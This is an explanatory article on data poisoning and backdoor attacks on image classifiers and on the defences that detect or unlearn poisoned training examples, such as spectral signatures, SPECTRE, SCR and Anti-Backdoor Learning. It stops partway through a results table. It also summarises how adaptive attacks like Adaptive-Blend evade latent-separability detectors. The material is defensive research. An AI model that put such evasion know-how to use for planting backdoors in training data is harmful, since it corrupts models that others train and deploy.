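# Anti-backdoor learning and the detection of poisoned training data

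## What is a poisoned training set, and what can a defender do about it?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters part of a training set and waits for somebody else to train on it. Some poisoning only makes the model worse, for instance by scattering wrong labels across the data. A backdoor attack trains the model to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on every other input, so its owner can run the usual tests and see nothing wrong.

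Poisoning attacks exploit the way people assemble training data. Deep networks need a lot of data, and Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* that builders often automate or outsource its collection, which makes strict supervision hard.

### A running example

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes of 5,000 each. Suppose an attacker takes 500 pictures from other classes, such as frogs and ships, pastes the same small patch into a corner of each, and relabels them all "airplane". The poisoning rate is 1% and airplane is the target class. That class now holds 5,500 images, about one in eleven of them poisoned, so the share of poisoned images is roughly nine times as high there as in the whole dataset. Several detectors therefore look for a suspicious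 class first and leave the other classes alone.

This is a dirty-label attack because the attacker changed the labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker would alter only pictures of airplanes and leave their labels unchanged. A person checking labels against pictures would then find no mistakes.

Many attacks need fewer than the 500 poisoned images in the running example. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 at different poisoning rates, and four of them succeeded almost every time at 0.5%, or 250 images. They also report that some strong attacks still work with 50 or 100. So a filter that catches 90% of the poison in the running example leaves 50 images, which may be enough for an attack to work.

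In the usual threat model, the attacker controls part of the dataset (at most half, in Qi and colleagues' version) but not the training run. The attacker may also know the network's design and the defence. The defender holds the whole dataset and can train on it in any way, but lacks information about the attack. In *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the defender does not know whether the data is poisoned, how much of it is, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target.

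### How a network learns the backdoor

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class. Training compares those probabilities with the picture's label using a loss, most often the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the labelled class. A model guessing among ten classes has *p* = 0.1 and a loss of about 2.3. At *p* = 0.99 the loss is about 0.01.

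In gradient descent, the training program calculates how the loss on a batch of images would change with each parameter, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Gradient ascent moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which raises the loss. Defenders use it for unlearning, which means stopping a model from fitting examples they have singled out.

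On the poisoned dataset, the quantity that training drives down has two parts:

total loss = loss on the 49,500 clean images + loss on the 500 poisoned images

Ordinary training reduces the loss on clean and poisoned images without distinguishing between them. The easiest way to reduce the loss on the poisoned images is to learn that the patch means "airplane", since patched frogs and ships have little else in common that would predict the label. No clean image contains the patch, so learning this rule barely increases the loss on clean images, and a backdoored model can still perform well on them.

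The defences involve a network's internal features and its neurons. A network processes a picture in layers, and its internal features are the long list of numbers that describes the picture in the last layers before the answer. Pictures that the network treats alike tend to have similar features. Some detectors rely on latent separability, the assumption that the poisoned and clean "airplanes" form distinct groups in those features. A neuron is a single unit that combines its inputs using a set of weights. Image networks group neurons into filters, each applying one small pattern of weights across the whole picture.

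### Measuring an attack and a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that a trained model classifies correctly, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 of them airplanes. If the tester adds the patch to the other 9,000 and the model classifies 8,910 of them as airplanes, the ASR is 99%. Qi and colleagues leave out the real airplanes because the model should classify those as airplanes anyway. In their tests of a patch attack on ResNet-18, a common image network, the backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 93.8% and an ASR of 100%. The same network trained on clean data had an accuracy of 94.1%, so clean accuracy alone hardly reveals the backdoor.

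Detectors are evaluated with different metrics. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate (TPR) or recall, is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean examples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

When few training images are poisoned, a detector with a low false-positive rate (FPR) can still discard more clean images than poisoned ones. Yang and colleagues tested detectors on a case that matches the running example, a patch attack on 1% of CIFAR-10. Their method, SCR, had a true-positive rate (TPR) of 98.2% and an FPR of 1.02%. It caught 491 of the 500 poisoned images but also flagged about 505 of the 49,500 clean ones, so just under half of the images it flagged were poisoned. PSBD, which measures how predictions shift when parts of the network are randomly switched off,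 caught all 500 poisoned images. But its FPR was 11.31%, or about 5,600 clean images, so only about 8% of its flagged images were poisoned.

The harm from discarding clean images depends on how much data there is to spare. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) reports a CIFAR-10 test at a 10% poisoning rate in which its defence, HARVEY, caught every patched image but with a precision of only 55.69%, which implies that it discarded nearly 4,000 clean images. The model trained on the remaining data still reached 93.34% clean accuracy, against 93.80% with no defence. For a dataset of this kind, missing a poisoned image usually does more harm than discarding a clean one.

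### Attacks that recur in the results

Researchers test their defences against a common set of attacks but don't always use the same names for them. The label-consistent attack, for example, appears as LC, CL or CLB. The descriptions here follow Yang and colleagues, except for the description of Narcissus, which they did not test.

| Attack | What serves as the trigger | Labels of poisoned examples |
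|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A small fixed patch | Changed |
| Blended | A fixed pattern mixed into the image | Changed |
| WaNet | A slight warping of the image | Changed |
| SIG | A wave-like pattern laid over the image | Unchanged |
| Label-consistent | A pattern, helped by noise that suppresses the image's natural features | Unchanged |
| Narcissus | Optimised, barely visible noise tied to the target class's own features | Unchanged |
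| Adaptive-Blend | A variant of Blended designed to weaken latent separability | Changed |

The poisoning rate matters as much as the choice of attack, so results on "BadNets" from two papers can reflect problems of quite different difficulty. Li and colleagues ran their main ABL experiments at a rate of 10%, or 5,000 poisoned images on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues looked for the lowest rate at which each attack still worked well, reasoning that a real attacker would prefer it and that it is harder to defend against.

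### Three points at which to act

In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort defences against poisoning by whether they act before, during or after training.

Before training the final model, the defender can filter the data by scoring every example and discarding the suspicious ones. Most of these filters get their scores from another model, which the defender trains on the poisoned data, backdoor included, and never deploys. SCR, confusion training and ASSET all work this way. Confusion training, the method of Qi and colleagues, uses randomly mislabelled clean images to stop a model from fitting ordinary data while it continues to fit the poison. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) pushes the loss down on trusted images and up on suspicious ones until the two groups separate. Qi and colleagues point out that a small network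 can clean the dataset and a much larger one of any design can then train on it.

A defender can instead change the training itself. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) isolates a few examples that the model learns suspiciously fast, then unlearns them in the same run. Because the defence is part of the training procedure, a team that wants to use a different procedure has to make the two compatible. The HARVEY paper calls its method a training-time defence, but the method also filters the data. It trains one model to be as backdoored as possible, uses that model to identify the poisoned examples, and then trains a fresh model on the rest.

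A defender's last opportunity to act is after the model has been trained. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), a method for locating and removing the neurons that carry the backdoor. It suits someone who has downloaded a model and never saw its training data. It also covers a stronger attacker who ran the training as well as supplying the data. However, RNP repairs only the model, so the poisoned dataset remains as dangerous as before to the next person who trains on it.

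### What each method needs

In practice, most defenders need to know whether they have any examples they can trust, because defense methods differ a good deal in how many they require. These examples form a clean reference set, a small collection that the defender believes to be free of poison.

| Method | Where it acts | Trusted clean examples | Must they have labels? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
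| ABL | Training | None | – | Full control of training; a share of the data to isolate, fixed in advance (1% in the main tests) |
| HARVEY | Data splitting, then training | None | – | Control of training, with several rounds before the final model |
| ASSET | Data | 1,000 images in its tests | No | A model trained on the poisoned data |
| Confusion training | Data | 2,000 by default on CIFAR-10; 250 also tested | No, in practice | A model trained on the poisoned data, then trained further |
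| SCR | Data | 30 per class by default | Yes | A model trained on the poisoned data; a single target class |
| RNP | Finished model | 500 images in its main tests | Yes | Access to the model's weights |

ASSET and RNP both require clean images, so a defender who has none cannot use them as published. This makes them reference-dependent, even though ASSET needs no labels and RNP does not use the poisoned dataset. ABL and HARVEY are reference-free because they need no clean images, and Zhao and Wressnegger put three other training-time defences, DBD, D-ST and CBD, in the same group.

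Papers disagree about how much clean data confusion training needs and whether it must be labelled. Pan and colleagues say the method needs at least 2,000 labelled clean images. Qi and colleagues assume labels when they first explain it, but their implementation uses the backdoored model to label the clean images, since the model is still accurate on them. They also ran the method with as few as 250 images. Detection mostly remained effective, though the false-positive rate sometimes exceeded 20%. Even then, models trained on the remaining CIFAR-10 data kept a clean accuracy above 91%.

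When a method needs a fixed number of images per class, the total grows with the number of classes. SCR's 30 images per class come to 300 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 3,000 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

Detectors that need no clean data can still rely on other assumptions. SPECTRE, which searches a model's features for statistical outliers, needs no reference set, but in the comparison by Yang and colleagues it received the target class and the number of poisoned examples, neither of which a real defender would know. Pan and colleagues object to this kind of removal budget, a fixed number of examples to flag whatever their scores, because the poisoning rate is hard to estimate accurately.

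To obtain trusted examples, Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders take their own photographs or use a source they have reason to trust. Defenders can also select examples from the suspect dataset and inspect them, but clean-label attacks make this unreliable because a poisoned image of an airplane can pass inspection if it has the right label. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) addresses this problem. A stealthy poisoned example could be included in the reference set by mistake, but many defences assume the set is perfectly clean and report results only for that case.

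## Do a trained model's features and outputs give poisoned examples away?

A model trained on the running example classifies both a real airplane and a patched frog as airplanes, but it relies on features such as wings and sky for the airplane and on the patch for the frog. The oldest detectors therefore search each class for images that the model processes differently from the rest.

A trigger can outweigh everything else in an image. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) pasted a trigger onto random images that belonged to no class. Their backdoored traffic-sign models still assigned at least 98.7% of these images to the target class.

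### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this idea into a procedure that needs no clean data. The defender runs every training image through the trained model and records the activations, or neuron outputs, of the last hidden layer. For each class, the defender compresses each image's activations to about ten numbers, because distances become less informative when every point has thousands of coordinates. The k-means algorithm then divides the class into two groups, placing each image in the group whose centre is nearer.

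Since k-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests:

- **Size.** Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, at worst 70/30. In a poisoned class, the smaller group was usually about as large as the poisoned share.
- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how close points are to their own group compared with the other one. A score above a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 suggests poison.
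- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspect group and uses it to classify that group. Real airplanes mostly come back as airplanes, but patched frogs come back as frogs because the new model never learned what the patch means.

Reclassification worked best, though it costs an extra training run.

The clustering was almost perfect in these tests. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it sorted 99.97% of images correctly when 10% were poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. But the triggers were plain, such as a sticky note on a stop sign, and poison made up roughly 10% to 33% of the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the groups separate poorly when the trigger is subtler, such as a single pixel on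 CIFAR-10.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each image a score instead of splitting each class in two. Their method has six steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and record the features *R(x)* of every image *x*.
2. Take one class and subtract its average features, *R̄*, from those of each image. This is called centring.
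3. Find *v*, the direction in which the centred features vary most. Mathematically, *v* is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one row of centred features per image.
4. Score each image by its squared projection onto that direction: τ(*x*) = ((*R(x)* − *R̄*) · *v*)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.
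6. Repeat for every class, then train a new model from scratch on what remains.

Suppose a class contains eight clean images and two poisoned ones, and the model represents each image with two features. The average feature vector is (0, 2).

| Images | Features | Centred features | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clean (two at +2, two at −2) | (±2, 1) | (±2, −1) | 1 |
| 4 clean (two at +2, two at −2) | (±2, −1) | (±2, −3) | 9 |
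| 2 poisoned | (0, 10) | (0, 8) | 64 |

The squares of the centred values add up to 32 for the first feature and 168 for the second. The two features do not vary together, so *v* points along the second, and each score is the square of the second centred value. A defender who expects two poisoned images removes three, in this case both poisoned images and one of the clean images that scored 9.

Tran and colleagues also proved when the method is guaranteed to work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. If the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, some cut-off on the score puts all but a share ε of each group on the correct side. In the running example, ε is one in eleven, so the averages must be about 8σ apart. With 125 poisoned images instead of 500, the required distance is nearly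 16σ. The method can succeed with less separation, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class. The filter removed all of them in nine of the sixteen main tests. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained model's attack success rate was only 2.0%. The same calculation failed on raw pixels because clean pictures vary too much. Training amplifies the trigger in the model's features because the trigger predicts the label so well.

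The method applies its removal budget to every class. In the running example, a defender who correctly expected 500 poisoned images would discard 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total. Even if these included all 500 poisoned images, the defender would also discard about 14% of the clean data.

Subtler attacks can also evade the scores. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures with 100 poisoned images in the target class and let the method flag up to 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned images, even though the testers had revealed which class to search. Spectral signatures are still used as a first filter, for example in *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves.

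### Allowing for ordinary variation

Differences among the clean airplane images can hide the poisoned ones. In the small example, suppose the first feature of the clean images is ±6 instead of ±2. Its squares now add up to 288, more than the second feature's 168, so *v* points along the first feature. Every clean image scores 36 and both poisoned images score 0, so the defender removes three clean images and keeps both poisoned ones.

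Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) observed this failure on CIFAR-10 in *SPECTRE*. When 64 to 256 images carried a one-pixel trigger, spectral signatures removed clean images, and the retrained model had a higher ASR than a model with no defence.

Their method, SPECTRE, first rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the modified example, the clean images have a standard deviation of 6 in the first feature and 1 in the second. Dividing by these values puts the clean images at (±1, ±1) and the poisoned ones at (0, 10). The second feature now varies most across all the images, and the scores, measured from the clean average, are 1 for clean images and 100 for poisoned ones.

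A real defender does not know which images are clean and so cannot measure their spread directly. SPECTRE instead estimates it with robust statistics, which are methods whose results a small share of bad data cannot shift far. The number of examples these methods need grows with the square of the number of features, and Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 features but only about 5,000 images per class. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the features to a smaller set of directions. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a theoretical case in which the filter fails to reduce the share of poison if the defender skips whitening or estimates the spread with ordinary statistics.

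SPECTRE also changes the score to combine an image's distance along the top direction with its distance from the centre in all directions, since the poison may spread over several directions. In a test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the dataset, while the combined score left none. The defender still has to estimate how much poison there is.

SCAn, the method of Tang and colleagues, compares classes with one another. It treats an image's features as the sum of two parts:

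features = identity of the class + variation of the individual image

For a traffic sign, the variation might come from lighting or camera angle. SCAn assumes that this variation follows the same distribution in every class, so it can learn normal variation from the whole dataset. It then checks whether one identity or two better explains each class. An "airplane" class that also contains patched frogs should fit two identities better. The method needs some clean data, and Tang and colleagues tried amounts between 1% and 10% of the training set.

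Tang and colleagues designed SCAn with a harder, source-specific attack in mind. In this attack, called TaCT, the trigger works only on images from chosen classes. The model has to use the picture as well as the trigger, so its features for poisoned images move closer to those for clean ones. In one test, the model classified 97% of triggered images from the chosen class as the target class, but only 12.1% of those from other classes. Tang and colleagues found activation clustering, among other defences, inadequate against TaCT.

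When a trigger changes from image to image, the poisoned images may not share a single pattern. *The “Beatrix” Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with Gram matrices, which are tables of products between pairs of features. These tables show which features are active together, so the method, Beatrix, can detect an unusual combination even when each feature looks normal by itself. It learns what is normal for a class from clean examples.

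### Disturbing the input and watching the output

Some detectors need only the model's predictions. STRIP overlays other images on a suspect image and records how the prediction changes. If a truck covers part of a clean frog, the model may predict "frog", "truck" or something else. The model may keep predicting "airplane" for a patched frog, whatever the overlay, as long as the patch still works.

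STRIP measures this stability by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the probabilities the model gives each class. With ten classes, entropy is about 2.3 when all are equally likely and about 0.08 when one has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest. Low entropy across the disturbed copies is therefore suspicious. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes STRIP as a filter for inputs to a finished model, and reports an attack whose triggered images had about the same entropy as clean ones. Researchers also use STRIP to search training data.

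Scaled prediction consistency (SPC) brightens the image instead. The defender multiplies every pixel value by 2, then by 3, and so on up to 12, and calculates:

SPC(*x*) = number of scales at which the predicted class stays the same ÷ 11

A backdoored model should keep predicting the target class at most scales, so a high value suggests poison. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, found several reasons this fails. Pixel values have a maximum, so scaling can turn a trigger white until it vanishes or blends into the background. A dark object in a clean image, however, may keep its shape and its predicted class.

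Their optimised version adds a mask that hides most of the image and keeps the region where the trigger has its effect. It also darkens the image slightly before scaling, which helps preserve the trigger. Each scale contributes +1 if the prediction stays the same and −1 if it changes, and the method flags an image whose average is above zero. The defender does not know the right mask, so the algorithm alternates between finding a small mask that keeps predictions stable for the currently suspected images and using that mask to update the list of suspected images. This requires no clean images or hand-chosen threshold.

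Pal and colleagues compared detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned image looks more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the optimised version of SPC averaged 0.89, against 0.66 for plain SPC and 0.85 for STRIP. STRIP was better on most of the ordinary attacks, scoring 0.996 on Blended. On Adaptive-Blend, however, it scored only 0.14, against 0.90 for the optimised version. The optimised version did little better than guessing (0.58) on DFST, an attack that works through a network's deeper features.

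Detecting most of the poisoned images did not always produce a good model after retraining. On CIFAR-10, the optimised version also flagged 10% to 16% of clean images, and after a patch attack, retraining on the unflagged images reduced clean accuracy from 88.4% to 81.4%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it detected 93.5% of Blended images, but the retrained model still had an ASR of 89.3%. The poisoning rate was 10%, so the poisoned images it missed made up about 0.65% of the original dataset.

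Pal and colleagues also optimised a trigger against their own method and still measured an average AUROC of 0.95 after training a new model. They report a standard deviation of 0.33 over three runs, which is too large for that average because AUROC cannot exceed 1. One of the figures is probably a misprint.

### The latent separability assumption

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn all rely on latent separability, the assumption that a model trained on poisoned data will represent the target class as two distinct groups, one clean and one poisoned, and every other class as a single group.

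In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023), Qi, Xie and colleagues, several of whom also developed confusion training, tried to break the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in a model's features. They suggest two reasons why the groups usually separate. The trigger has to produce a signal strong enough to override the rest of the picture, and the model can learn the trigger as a shortcut that has little to do with recognising objects. Their two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, counter both effects, so that the model mixes the trigger with the ordinary content of the image.

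In their main experiment, Qi and colleagues mislabelled 150 CIFAR-10 images as the target class, or 0.3% of the training set. They compared their attacks with six existing ones and averaged results over three runs. Random flips and crops during training can affect detection, so the researchers trained models with and without these changes and reported whichever result was better for the defender.

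| Detector | Detection rate on six existing attacks | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9% | 0% |

The new attacks remained effective after filtering. Adaptive-Blend had an ASR of 76.5% without a defence and between 62% and 78% after filtering and retraining. Adaptive-Patch had an ASR of 97.5% without a defence and between 93% and 97.5% after filtering and retraining. The silhouette score of the target class was above 0.25 for all six existing attacks but only about 0.1 for the new ones. Adaptive-Blend was harder to detect than the ordinary Blended attack but less effective, since the Blended attack had an ASR of 89.0% without a defence.

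Some of the zeros in the table are due to the small number of poisoned images. Activation clustering and SCAn also missed every image from the ordinary Blended attack, but caught 85.3% and 94.7% of them when Qi and colleagues doubled the number from 150 to 300. SPECTRE's failure is stronger evidence against the assumption, because SPECTRE caught 84% of ordinary Blended images even when there were only 50.

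The attacks became much easier to detect as the number of mislabelled images approached 1,000. On VGG-16, another common image network, spectral signatures caught more than half of each attack's poison. Qi and colleagues also used the true labels to find the best dividing line between clean and poisoned features. The two groups still differed somewhat, so the poison was distinguishable from clean data even though the attacks had hidden it from these four detectors.

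Detectors that use the model's outputs do not assume latent separability, but they can still perform poorly when the poisoning rate is low. With 150 poisoned images, STRIP caught 17.3% of them under the ordinary Blended attack and 0.7% under Adaptive-Blend. In tests by Pal and colleagues, STRIP scored nearly perfectly on Blended, but the poisoning rate was more than thirty times as high.

### Replies since 2025

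One response is FLARE, a 2025 method by Hou and colleagues that takes activations from many layers of the network and searches for the combination that best separates poisoned examples from clean ones. It needs no clean data. When Yang and colleagues compared it with their own method, SCR, FLARE caught nearly all the poisoned images from some attacks but only 1% of those from Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10.

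SCR uses clean references to work out what each image's features would look like without poison. For an image labelled "airplane", it takes the features *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on of the clean reference airplanes and finds the weighted average that comes closest to the image's own features *h*. It chooses the weights α to minimise

‖*h* − Σ αⱼ*h*ⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖²

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The second term discourages the method from relying too heavily on a few references. A jet on a runway might come out as a blend of several reference jets and runways. No reference contains the trigger, so its effect should mostly remain in the residual, the difference between the image's features and the blend.

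A large residual alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because 30 reference images cannot represent every unusual airplane. SCR therefore looks for a shift shared by many residuals in a class. It models the class's residuals as a mixture of two groups, one centred on zero and the other on a vector *u*, which it estimates from the data.

SCR next screens the classes by measuring the length of *u* for each one, adjusted for the number of features. It treats a class as suspicious if this value exceeds the median across all classes by more than ten times the typical deviation from that median. It then scores images only in suspicious classes, by how far each image's residual extends in the direction of *u*. To set the cut-off, SCR reconstructs each clean reference from the others and chooses a value that should flag about 1% of clean images.

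Yang and colleagues removed or replaced these parts one at a time. The figures are detection rate / false-positive rate in per cent, averaged over the attacks on each dataset.

| Version of SCR | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.71 / 1.96 | 99.87 / 0.43 | 99.81 / 0.23 |
| Average of all references instead of fitted weights | 90.51 / 0.58 | 77.48 / 0.01 | 44.44 / 0.04 |
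| Average of the five closest references | 80.08 / 0.37 | 88.36 / 0.01 | 65.56 / 0.04 |
| Closest reference only | 18.13 / 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Score by size of residual, ignoring direction | 70.23 / 0.72 | 15.97 / 0.02 | 25.48 / 0.03 |
| No class screening | 99.81 / 47.07 | 99.87 / 56.22 | 99.81 / 63.03 |

Without class screening, SCR still finds the poison, but its FPR rises from at most 1.96% to between 47% and 63%, even though the cut-off is meant to flag about 1% of clean images. Yang and colleagues explain that SCR fits the direction *u* to the images it is inspecting, so in a clean class it picks up chance patterns in them. The references are not used in that fit, so they score lower and the cut-off ends up too low.

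Screening protects clean data by stopping this step from running on most classes. On the original, unpoisoned versions of all three datasets, SCR flagged no class and so removed nothing, whereas spectral signatures would have removed its full budget of images anyway. But SCR has no other protection for clean data, so a clean class flagged by mistake could lose a large share of its images.

SCR relies on a weaker form of latent separability. In one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, clean and poisoned images overlapped in the model's features but separated more clearly in the residuals. The poisoned residuals must still shift in a common direction, and SCR works best when one class stands out from the rest. Yang and colleagues designed SCR for attacks with a single target class and left attacks with several target classes to future work.

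## How does Anti-Backdoor Learning train on poisoned data?

Poisoned images may stand out from clean ones during training even if they don't in the finished model. Li and colleagues trained a small network, WideResNet-16-1, on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks, each with a poisoning rate of 10%, and recorded the average loss on clean and poisoned images at each epoch. In every case, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

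The loss on poisoned examples fell more slowly for SIG, feature collision and the latent backdoor attack. The last two work through a network's internal features, which slowed the drop somewhat, but the loss still fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. Li and colleagues also found this gap on traffic signs and on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, where they tested three attacks. For a patch attack, the loss fell faster at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 5% or 1%.

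The running example suggests why. Clean pictures of frogs and ships vary widely and some are hard to classify, while the model can label the poisoned ones from the patch alone. ABL depends on Li and colleagues' argument that attackers cannot easily give up this simplicity, because a trigger that is hard to learn either works less well or needs more poisoned images. If they are right, the strongest attacks are also the easiest to notice.

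### Why deleting low-loss images is not enough

If a defender stopped after five epochs and deleted the images with the lowest loss, some poisoned images would remain because their loss is still high at that point. The loss curves don't show these images separately because they plot averages. Attacks that need only 50 or 100 remaining poisoned images include Trojan, whose trigger comes from reverse-engineering a trained model, and Dynamic, whose trigger changes from image to image.

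Waiting longer makes the filter less accurate, because many clean images also have a low loss after about 20 epochs. Li and colleagues tested this with a patch attack, selecting the 1% of images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training. Only 26% of the selected images were poisoned on CIFAR-10 and 21% on the ImageNet subset, though 89% were poisoned on traffic signs.

A poisoned image has a low loss because the model has already learned from it, so deleting the image at that point does not remove the backdoor. ABL therefore first widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images, and later makes the model unlearn what it learned from the isolated images.

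### Isolating the suspicious images

For the first 20 epochs, ABL replaces the ordinary loss with one that changes direction at a threshold γ:

first-stage loss = average over all images of sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss on one image, and sign(ℓ − γ) is +1 when ℓ is above the threshold γ and −1 when it is below. Training therefore lowers the loss on an image when it is above γ and raises it when it is below. Li and colleagues call this local gradient ascent. They set γ to 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the labelled class. The losses on clean images tend to stay near γ.

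The same rule applies to the poisoned images, but their loss falls so quickly that the rule fails to contain it. Cross-entropy loss contributes to this because the push on the network's raw score for the labelled class is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of that class, so the push shrinks as *p* approaches 1.

| Probability of the labelled class | Loss | Direction of training | Strength of the push |
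|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.20 | Down | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.36 | Up | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.01 | Up | 0.01 |

The training method pushes the loss back up strongly for a clean image that has just crossed the loss threshold, but barely at all for a patched frog image once the model's confidence in its label has jumped to 99%.

At the end of the 20th epoch, ABL ranks the images by loss and isolates the lowest 1%. In the patch-attack test, this raised the poisoned share of the isolated images from 26% to 100% on CIFAR-10, and to 100% on the other two datasets. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 gave the same result, although a higher threshold made training less stable.

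Li and colleagues concluded that the exact threshold matters little, but they measured this precision only for a patch attack at a 10% poisoning rate. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), which uses ABL for comparison, describes the threshold as sensitive to the attack.

Li and colleagues also used activation clustering and spectral signatures to select 1% of the images under six attacks. Both methods were precise on BadNets and Trojan but did poorly on Blended, Dynamic, SIG and the label-consistent attack. ABL had the highest average precision. Li and colleagues suggest that complex triggers spread across the whole image produce features that are hard to tell apart.

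The exact form of the first-stage loss may not be essential. Flooding, a technique for preventing overfitting, uses the loss |ℓ − *b*| + *b*, which also reverses the gradient when ℓ falls below a fixed level *b*. It worked about as well as ABL's loss against four attacks, though slightly worse on Blended and Dynamic. Label smoothing, which discourages a model from becoming too confident, was much less effective.

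### Unlearning the backdoor

The second stage divides the dataset into the isolated 1% and the remaining 99%:

second-stage loss = average loss on the remaining images − average loss on the isolated images

Reducing this quantity fits the model to the remaining images while raising its loss on the isolated ones. Li and colleagues call this global gradient ascent because, unlike the earlier ascent, it doesn't stop at a threshold.

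At a poisoning rate of 10%, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned images. ABL isolates 500 images, so even if all of them are poisoned, 4,500 poisoned images remain among the other 49,500. The model continues to train on all 4,500, which is far more than most attacks need.

Unlearning can still work because the poisoned images all link the patch to the same label, "airplane". If the model stops using the patch as a clue in 500 images, it should also stop using it in the rest. The formula also gives the isolated images extra weight. It averages each group separately, so one isolated image counts for 1/500 and one remaining image for only 1/49,500. The 4,500 poisoned images in the larger group make up one eleventh of its average. If the model is equally confident about the isolated and the remaining poisoned images, the pressure to forget the patch is therefore eleven times the pressure to keep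 it.

This weighting can also damage the model. The loss −log *p* has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can keep changing parameters after the backdoor is gone, including ones the model needs for clean images.

In their experiments, Li and colleagues added a step between the two stages. After isolating the images, they trained the model on the full dataset for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy. They then unlearned the backdoor during the last 20 epochs, using a learning rate, or step size, of 0.0001, a thousandth of the rate in the first stage. The model therefore trains on every poisoned image for most of the run and loses the backdoor only at the end.

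The timing of isolation had a modest effect. With isolation after 10, 20, 30 or 40 epochs, the final ASR ranged from 1.12% to 4.05% for BadNets and from 18.46% to 25.33% for Dynamic. Isolating more than 1% of the images reduced the ASR further but also lowered clean accuracy, because the set to unlearn then included more clean images.

### Results in the original tests

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.73% to 7.69%. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the best of three competing methods, reduced it only to 20.40%, even though it used clean data equal to 5% of the training set. In tests with fewer attacks, ABL's average ASR was 7.27% on traffic signs and 6.00% on the ImageNet subset.

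Average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher with ABL (84.76%) than without a defence (83.55%). This comparison favours ABL because Li and colleagues trained the undefended models without data augmentation (random changes such as flips and crops), but used it during ABL's 60 middle epochs to improve accuracy.

ABL also did worse against some attacks than its average ASR suggests, leaving an ASR of 16.23% for Blended, 18.46% for Dynamic and 29.81% for the composite attack, which builds its trigger from features of ordinary images. NAD did better on Blended, at 4.56%. Li and colleagues suspect that triggers like those of Blended and SIG are hard to isolate and unlearn because they mix with the background and clean images can contain similar patterns. This explanation fits Blended better than SIG, since ABL left an ASR of only 0.09% for SIG on CIFAR-10.

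Li and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for four attacks while still isolating 1% of the images. The figures are the ASR after ABL.

| Attack | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
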